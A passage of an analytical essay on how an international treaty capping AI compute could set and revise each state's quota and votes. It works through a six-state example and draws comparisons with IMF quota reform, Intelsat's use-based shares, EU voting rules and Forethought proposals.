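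If the cap rises to 150, the states can bring every share into line with the measure without taking compute from any state, because A's share would fall to 40 percent if it received none of the increase. A rise of a third would be enough. But A could vote down any distribution that lowered its share. B could vote down an increase of the same percentage for every state, whereas China cannot block one alone at the IMF. The likely outcomes are an equal percentage increase, if B wants more compute badly enough, or no increase.

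A cut in the cap is the most dangerous case for B. If the total falls to 80 and the others absorb the whole cut, A's share rises to 75 percent, while B falls to 12.5 percent of the votes and loses its power to block. B would presumably refuse, so the cap could stay at 100 even if all six governments thought 80 was safer.

A would keep its veto under all of these outcomes. If A stayed at 60 units, the cap would have to reach 400 before the other states had 85 percent of the votes. A would therefore be defending its share of the compute, so a treaty designer could not win it over just by promising that its veto was safe.

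### Intelsat, where shares followed use

Unlike the IMF, Intelsat revised its members' shares every year, and its leading member, the United States, accepted less control over time. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964, and it built and ran the first global system of communications satellites.

The United States began with about 60 percent of the votes in Intelsat, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought. A limit on new members' shares kept the American share above 50 percent. Important decisions also needed votes worth 12.5 percent from other members, so the United States could block them but not make them alone. In return for these favourable terms, it promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. Its negotiators expected a worse deal then and tried to make the temporary one last as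 long as possible.

The permanent agreement, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), took effect in February 1973 and set each member's investment share equal to its percentage of all use of the satellites. Votes on the Board of Governors also depended on use, but no governor could cast more than 40 percent of them, and any excess went equally to the others. To make an important decision, the Board needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their votes. A member with 40 percent of the votes could block a decision by the first route alone but needed three allies to block one by the second.

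Intelsat's members recalculated their shares each year. *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), a paper from the negotiations, had argued that regular adjustment would keep the gap between ownership and use from growing. The American share was 19 percent by 1996, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* (2005) explains that the share was about 22 percent in 1999 because 22 percent of Intelsat's traffic went to or from the United States. Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* reported a rise of about two percentage points in one year. No IMF quota decision since the Sixth Review has moved the American share by as much as one percentage point.

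So a leading state has accepted both a limit on its votes and a rule that could lower its share without its agreement. It did so because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory, and expected its technological lead to shrink.

Intelsat is weaker evidence that a leading state would accept less compute. An Intelsat share was partly an obligation to provide capital, and it did not limit how much a country could use the satellites. Every user paid the same rates for the same service. A member whose share fell got back some of its capital and could make as many calls as before, whereas A would have to switch off chips if its compute quota fell.

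### A formula that binds

Under a binding formula, each state's quota would change with the measure, without a vote or the state's individual consent. With the cap at 100, A would fall to 45 units and B would rise to 35. If the states also cut the cap to 80, A would have 36 units, two-fifths less than at the start. B would have 28 and could expand despite the worldwide cut.

The IMF's record is a strong argument for an automatic rule. Its formula has tracked China's growth for years, but China's actual share has changed only when members voted to change it. Basic votes, the only part of the system that adjusts automatically, have kept their proportion of total votes. Members' shares in Intelsat rose and fell without a new bargain each time.

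But demand was much easier to measure for Intelsat. Its members could use more of the satellites whenever they were willing to pay, so a country's use showed how much it wanted. Under a compute cap, no state could legally use more than its quota, so a formula based on use would return roughly the same 60, 20 and 20 every year, however much B's needs had grown.

The states would need an outside measure, and governments would fight over it as IMF members have fought over GDP and openness. Governments would also have a reason to increase whatever was measured. If quotas depended on electricity supply, for example, a state might build power stations mainly to raise its quota. The formula would also need revising as AI technology changed, and A would probably demand a veto over those revisions, which would bring back the original problem.

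A weaker version would let states bargain within limits, as Ralph Bryant proposed for the IMF. If no share could be more than a fifth above or below the measure, A would get at most 54 percent and B at least 28 percent. Under a fixed cap, with the small states still at 20 units, A would have to give up 8 units, about half of what it would lose under the full formula. Unlike Bryant's limits, these would have to apply even if negotiations failed.

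### Votes apart from compute

A poor country that wants to borrow more from the IMF has to ask for more votes as well, because its quota affects both. States could avoid this link by setting votes separately from compute quotas. If A kept 60 votes regardless of its quota, it could give B 15 units without losing influence over later decisions. This might appeal to A if it cared more about control than the chips.

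B would have less reason to like separation, because it would get more compute but have little say over whether it could keep that compute. Separation may also discourage the largest members from contributing. Petróczy describes a 2007 model by Blomberg and Broz in which rich countries give the IMF more money when votes depend on contributions, because they then have more control over its use. Under a compute cap, A would contribute restraint instead of money, but it could similarly argue that its votes should reflect how much it was giving up.

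Capping votes can make an agreement harder to revise. With Intelsat's limit of 40 percent, A would lose 20 votes and each of the other five states would gain four, giving B 24 votes and each small state nine. A could still block any change under the 85 percent rule, and any two small states could now block one together.

Intelsat's second route would do more to limit A's power to block changes. If any five of the six states could approve a change, however many votes they held, A would need an ally to block it. The consent rule would still protect A's 60 units, but the other five could bring every state's share into line with the measure by raising the cap by a third and giving A none of the increase.

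State A, with 60 percent of the compute, could fairly object that five states with 40 percent would outvote it and that all five would gain by doing so. Intelsat's members had less reason to vote together against the United States, since reducing its share would not have given them more satellite service.

### Lower thresholds and double majorities

Lowering the voting threshold is probably the simplest proposal for ending the American veto at the IMF. A committee led by Trevor Manuel recommended 70 percent for major decisions, according to GlobalCapital's *Manuel demands IMF shake-up*. When the Executive Board discussed voting rules in July 2009, a number of directors were open to 70 or 75 percent, while others worried that a lower threshold would weaken groups in the minority (IMF 2009).

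Their worry would be justified in the example. At a threshold of 70 percent, B would lose its veto, but A would keep its own and could pass a change with the votes of just two small states. The three could raise the cap by 50 units and divide the new units among themselves. B would keep its original 20 units, but its share of the total would fall to 13.3 percent. At a threshold of 60 percent, A could pass any change alone.

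A lower threshold therefore removes the largest holder's veto only when that holder's share of the votes is fairly small. It would remove the United States' veto at the IMF, where the country has 16.49 percent of the votes. It could backfire in a compute agreement if votes followed chip ownership, since the United States may well hold a majority of the world's AI chips.

Double majority voting, which requires a majority of countries as well as a majority of quota-weighted votes, would protect B better. *Bridging the democratic deficit* (Chowla, Oatham and Wren, 2007) recommended it for every IMF decision, and *IMF Governance* (G-24, 2012) listed it among the main proposals for reforming the Fund.

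If a double majority replaced the 85 percent rule in the example, a change would need four of the six states and more than half of the weighted votes. A would need three other states to pass anything, but it would keep its veto because the others have only 40 votes between them. Any three states could also block a change, even three small ones with 15 units in all. This could cause the gridlock that some IMF directors feared when they opposed double majorities in 2009.

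The European Union limits its largest members' power to block more directly. Most of its laws need the support of governments representing 65 percent of the population, but a proposal that falls short of that threshold still passes unless at least four governments vote against it, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). This keeps the three largest members from blocking a law by themselves. A similar rule for compute would also need to prevent many small holders from voting themselves a large holder's share.

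### Growth for states below their measure

In 2006 the IMF gave all its new quotas to four underrepresented countries, and almost the whole increase changed shares. A compute agreement could do this routinely by reserving any growth in the cap for states whose shares are below their measure, except for what the other states need to keep their shares from falling below theirs. In the example, a rise of 33.3 units would make every share match the measure, with 26.7 going to B and 6.7 to the small states. A would keep its 60 units.

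This rule is gentler on A than a binding formula under a fixed cap, but it gives B a stake in raising the cap whether or not that is safe. The cap exists to limit a danger, and governments should not raise it just to settle an argument over shares. The rule also does nothing when the cap is falling. IMF members could double quotas in 2010 without giving the Fund much more to lend because they cut its credit lines at the same time. A compute agreement could do the same only if it already had a large pool of temporary allotments to convert.

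States could create such a pool at the start by leaving some units unallocated. Suppose they had divided only 80 of the 100 units, giving A 48, B 16 and the small states 16. At the first review they could give 16 of the remaining units to B and 4 to the small states. The quotas would then be 48, 32 and 20, close to the measure, without raising the cap or cutting anyone's quota.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes a related proposal for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would reserve a third of its equity for countries that follow its rules and for investors that join later.

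A reserve has two drawbacks. State A has to accept 48 units at the start instead of 60, which would mean idling chips if it already used more than 48. The reserve also works only once, and when it runs out, the states are back to a fixed cap with consent.

### A limit on change in each review

IMF members agreed in April 2026 to avoid "excessive change" in any member's share but did not say how much would be excessive. In 2018, by contrast, the World Bank limited any country's loss to 5 percent of its existing share.

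With a limit of five percentage points per review, A's share would fall from 60 to 45 percent over three reviews. Under the World Bank's limit, it could fall only to 57 percent in the first review and would take six reviews to reach 45 percent. Six reviews would take 30 years if held every five years, or six years if held yearly, as at Intelsat.

The designer also has to choose whether to limit the loss of share or the loss of units. The two limits have much the same effect under a fixed cap, but different effects when the cap falls. If the total dropped from 100 units to 80 and A's share fell by five points, from 60 percent to 55, A would have 44 units, a loss of 16. If A could lose no more than five units, it would still have 55, and its share would rise to almost 69 percent.

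A limit makes revision easier for A to accept, because A knows in advance the most it could lose at each review. But shares of compute can change within a year or two. If the measure moves by more than five points between reviews, B falls further behind even when the states make the largest change allowed. The limit also doesn't require any change, so A could refuse to revise the shares and still comply. The limit is therefore useful mainly with a binding formula.

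### Ratifying once

The US Congress took five years to approve the 2010 reform of IMF quotas, and it has yet to approve the increase agreed in 2023. Other legislatures have been slow too. In July 2009, more than a year after the Governors approved the 2008 package, the IMF's directors were still urging members to finish their domestic legal steps.

Under a compute treaty, legislatures could approve the method of revision once, at the start. B would then receive its units on the agreed date instead of waiting for A's legislature to act. This would not change which shares the states could agree on.

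The United States joined Intelsat through an executive agreement that Congress had authorised, according to the GAO, and the yearly changes in shares needed no new treaty. It helped that the American member, COMSAT, was a private company that raised its own capital, so Congress did not have to find money whenever the American share rose.

Legislators could reasonably refuse to give up decisions about such an important resource. They would not know how much compute later revisions might take from their state, and voters could hardly hold them responsible for a cut that a formula produced ten years later. The states could partly meet this objection by having legislatures authorise a range of quotas. For instance, A's legislature might approve any quota of at least 45 units and require a new vote for anything lower. A's government could then complete the change in the example without another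 vote, but a cut in the cap to 80 would require one.

Approval in advance does not stop a legislature from changing its mind. As Katkin describes, the US Congress passed a law in 2000 requiring Intelsat's privatisation, even though the United States had joined Intelsat under a treaty that nearly 150 countries had signed by then.

### A ban on side allotments

If B could rent 15 units from A, actual use would match the measure at 45, 35 and 20, but quotas and votes would not change. A would collect the rent and could take the units back when the contract ended. B would have much less reason to hold up other business until it got a larger quota.

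The IMF's credit lines have eased the pressure to revise shares in a similar way. Some governments anticipated this, and in 2009 they objected to giving the Fund more money without a change in how members governed it, according to Common Dreams' *IMF Voting Shares* (2009). The following year, members agreed on the largest realignment of shares in decades, although the financial crisis was also pushing them to act.

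A ban on side allotments would keep up the pressure to revise quotas, but B would bear most of the burden. It would go without compute that A was willing to share, perhaps for years, in the hope of a better quota later. B might also be tempted to build in secret. A compromise would allow rentals that lapsed at the next review, so B would begin each review about to lose its extra compute. That would make revision urgent, but again mainly for B, just as an IMF funding shortage mainly threatens countries that borrow.

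Rented units could also become part of B's quota after a fixed period, under Intelsat's principle that shares follow use. A would then probably refuse to rent out units for that long.

Intelsat also shows how hard such a ban is to enforce against a powerful member. Its members could object to a separate satellite system that would do it "significant economic harm", but Katkin thinks Intelsat probably had no way to enforce an objection. In 1984 President Reagan decided the United States needed competing systems. The following January, every other member supported a resolution urging members not to take part in systems linking the United States and Europe. American regulators approved such a system soon afterwards.

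### What the largest holders could accept

The incumbents' case against most of these rules is that A might not join under them. Without a cap, A could build more than anyone else, so it gives up the most by joining. If it stays out, the agreement covers only 40 of the 100 units, and A can add to its own 60 as fast as it likes. The others might then abandon their limits too. A cap that includes A, even an unfair one, could therefore prevent much more of the dangerous development than a fair cap that leaves A out.

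A also has good reason to fear the other members. Any change that lowers its share raises someone else's, so a majority that could revise quotas without A would be tempted to do so repeatedly. A's companies would then have to leave chips idle. If A's government gave up its veto, it would have to trust future members, whose interests it could not foresee, to stop at a fair share.

Forethought's overview of voting rules, a rough literature review, supports this case. It concludes that weighted voting makes powerful states more likely to join an organisation. It also tentatively suggests that the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, because other countries would not accept weighted votes. The IMF is probably better evidence, because the United States has remained a member for eight decades while its voting share fell by half, though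 nobody can know whether it would have left without its veto.

However, B must also join. If the treaty copies the IMF's rules, B can expect its share to stay near 20 percent however much its needs grow. It might then refuse to sign, or sign and hide data centres. The same overview associates weighted voting with lower compliance, which would be a serious weakness in an agreement meant to restrain its members. The IMF has managed well enough with a dissatisfied China because China kept lending. If B secretly broke the cap, the cap would fail much as it would if A had never joined. The incumbents' argument therefore supports giving A enough protection to join, but not so much that B has no reason to comply.

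Intelsat gave the United States control when its participation mattered most and promised the other members better terms later. Forethought's plan for an AGI project follows the same pattern. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, a share Forethought justifies as necessary for political feasibility. Major decisions, including amendments, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the nine founding members. The United States could block any of them but would need the support of five other founders to pass one. Members would have to replace these terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

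That is more power than the United States had at Intelsat after 1973. Even a proposal modeled on Intelsat starts with terms close to those of 1964 and postpones the larger concession. It also gives the leading state a reason to delay, since the temporary terms suit that state better than any likely replacement.

A treaty could reduce that advantage by settling what happens when talks fail. At the IMF, present shares continue unless members with 85 percent of the votes agree to change them, so the high threshold favours members who prefer the present shares. The states in the example could reverse this, though A might keep a full veto for the first few years. After that, A's share would move towards the measure by five points at each review unless states with 85 percent of the votes agreed to stop it. B, with 20 votes, could then block any attempt to stop the revision, as A could block a change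 in shares under the IMF's rules. A would know when it signed that it could lose no more than five points at each review, and the treaty could also guarantee it a minimum number of units.

A could still leave. In Stanford APARC's interview *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, Phillip Lipscy says that institutions in competitive fields tend either to adjust flexibly or to collapse as members leave. Intelsat adjusted for almost three decades, and then its leading member pushed to privatise it once cables and private satellites could do much of the same work. Its satellites kept operating under private owners, but nothing comparable would survive the end of a compute cap.

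The other members could not easily start a new agreement without A. When the main trading powers wanted stronger rules in the 1990s, they withdrew from the existing trade agreement and founded the World Trade Organization, and smaller countries had to follow or lose their benefits under the old agreement. Only states with most of the trade could have done this. B and the small states would hold only 40 percent of the compute between them, so they could not make the same threat.

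Whether A would accept a veto that expires depends partly on how it expects its lead to change. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States gave up control that it expected to lose anyway. Forethought points out that the United States may be less willing to give up control over AI if it expects its dominance to grow. But a government confident that its lead would grow might find a binding formula attractive, since the formula would raise its share, and B would then ask for a veto. The two states will probably find it easiest to agree on a revision rule while neither is sure which of them it will favour.
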